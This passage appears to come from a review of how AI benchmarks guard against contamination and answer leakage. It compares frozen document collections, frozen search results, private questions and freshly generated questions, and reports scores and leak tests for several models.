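Because the documents stay the same, a tester can change the search tool and the model separately:

| Model | Keyword search | Stronger search tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% when given all the supporting documents directly. Most of its failures with search therefore came from not finding the evidence or not using it well during a long search. On the live web, these failures would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a change in the search engine.

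A frozen collection also needs only one check for answer keys. Before the first test, the builder can search it for the benchmark's questions and delete any copies.

The main drawback is a loss of realism. Chen and colleagues dropped about a third of the original questions, mostly because they could not save or verify enough evidence, so the remaining questions may favour facts that are easy to document. The collection is also tiny compared with the web, and agents in the main tests saw only the first 512 tokens of each result.

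To test whether size mattered, the researchers expanded the collection to 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times as many. With the stronger search tool, the open model Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. With keyword search, it rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. They concluded that the smaller collection was adequate, but they tested only two models, both with low scores, so the result may not hold for leading agents. A later version, one of the benchmarks in *CORE* (2026), pairs questions from BrowseComp-Plus with a web collection of about 553 million documents. It includes only questions for which that collection supports every step towards the answer.

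*ForecastGym* freezes the search results instead of the documents. Every two days, its software sent queries to four commercial search services and saved the results, 131,000 in total. Models later read those results in order. This makes comparisons between models fair, but because models can't try better queries of their own, it doesn't measure the search skill that a search benchmark is meant to test.

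The saved results also show that the search service can affect scores more than the model does. Switching services changed Gemini's final Brier score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by 0.027 when given the same service's results.

Freezing the documents does not remove answers the model has already memorised. BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp, and *LiveBrowseComp* found that models can answer many of these without searching. Tao and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking each model only on questions that opened after that model's release.

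Time-limited retrieval has the same limitation. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models without search, so no web page could leak the answer. They first checked whether a model remembered a company's share price on a given day. If it did, they told it the date was a year earlier and asked it to predict that price. They counted a prediction within 3% of the true price as a leak, and found that leakage persisted across models and types of prompt.

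Some of those predictions could have been lucky. If a share's daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%, a forecaster who repeats today's price has about an 8% chance of being within 3% a year later. Even a perfect archive would not prevent the remaining leaks, because the later price is already in the model.

### Private and newly generated questions

If the questions and answers are private, as most of the Finance Agent Benchmark's are, an agent can't find the answer key online. But running the test can expose the questions, because the agent may send their wording to an outside search service. Han and colleagues warn that publishing an agent's search logs can also expose the test. A tester who publishes logs so that others can check them for leaks may therefore have to retire those questions.

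Another defence is to generate new questions whenever the old ones become public. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, built a system called FLAME that writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks. One model plans the steps of a solution, then writes a question to fit them, and a second model checks the result. The system produced 685 questions on corporate finance, 199 on personal finance and 970 on machine learning for $515 in total.

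To test for contamination, Islam and colleagues hid one of the wrong answers to each question and asked a model to guess it exactly. Even a model that can work out the right answer from the question usually can't work out which wrong answers the writer chose, so if it reproduces the hidden one, it has probably seen the question before. The researchers used only questions with short or numerical options, because nobody could be expected to guess a long sentence word for word.

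Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on the new FLAME finance questions than on two older financial sets, xFinBench and BizBench. This suggests that the older sets had leaked into the training data, but their options may simply be more predictable. For example, if the first three options are 4%, 6% and 8%, a model might guess 10% without having seen the question. Gemini's low success rate on FLAME is fairly reassuring because Gemini wrote those questions, which could have made the wrong answers easier for it to guess.

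The questions also seem reliable. Experts found no wrong answers in random samples of 80 corporate finance questions and 22 personal finance questions, though samples this small are consistent with true error rates of up to about 4% and 13%, respectively.

FLAME's test detects memorised questions, not memorised facts. It suits textbook problems, where the solver has to apply a method to the numbers in the question. In a search benchmark, a model could still answer a newly generated question by recalling the figure it asks for.
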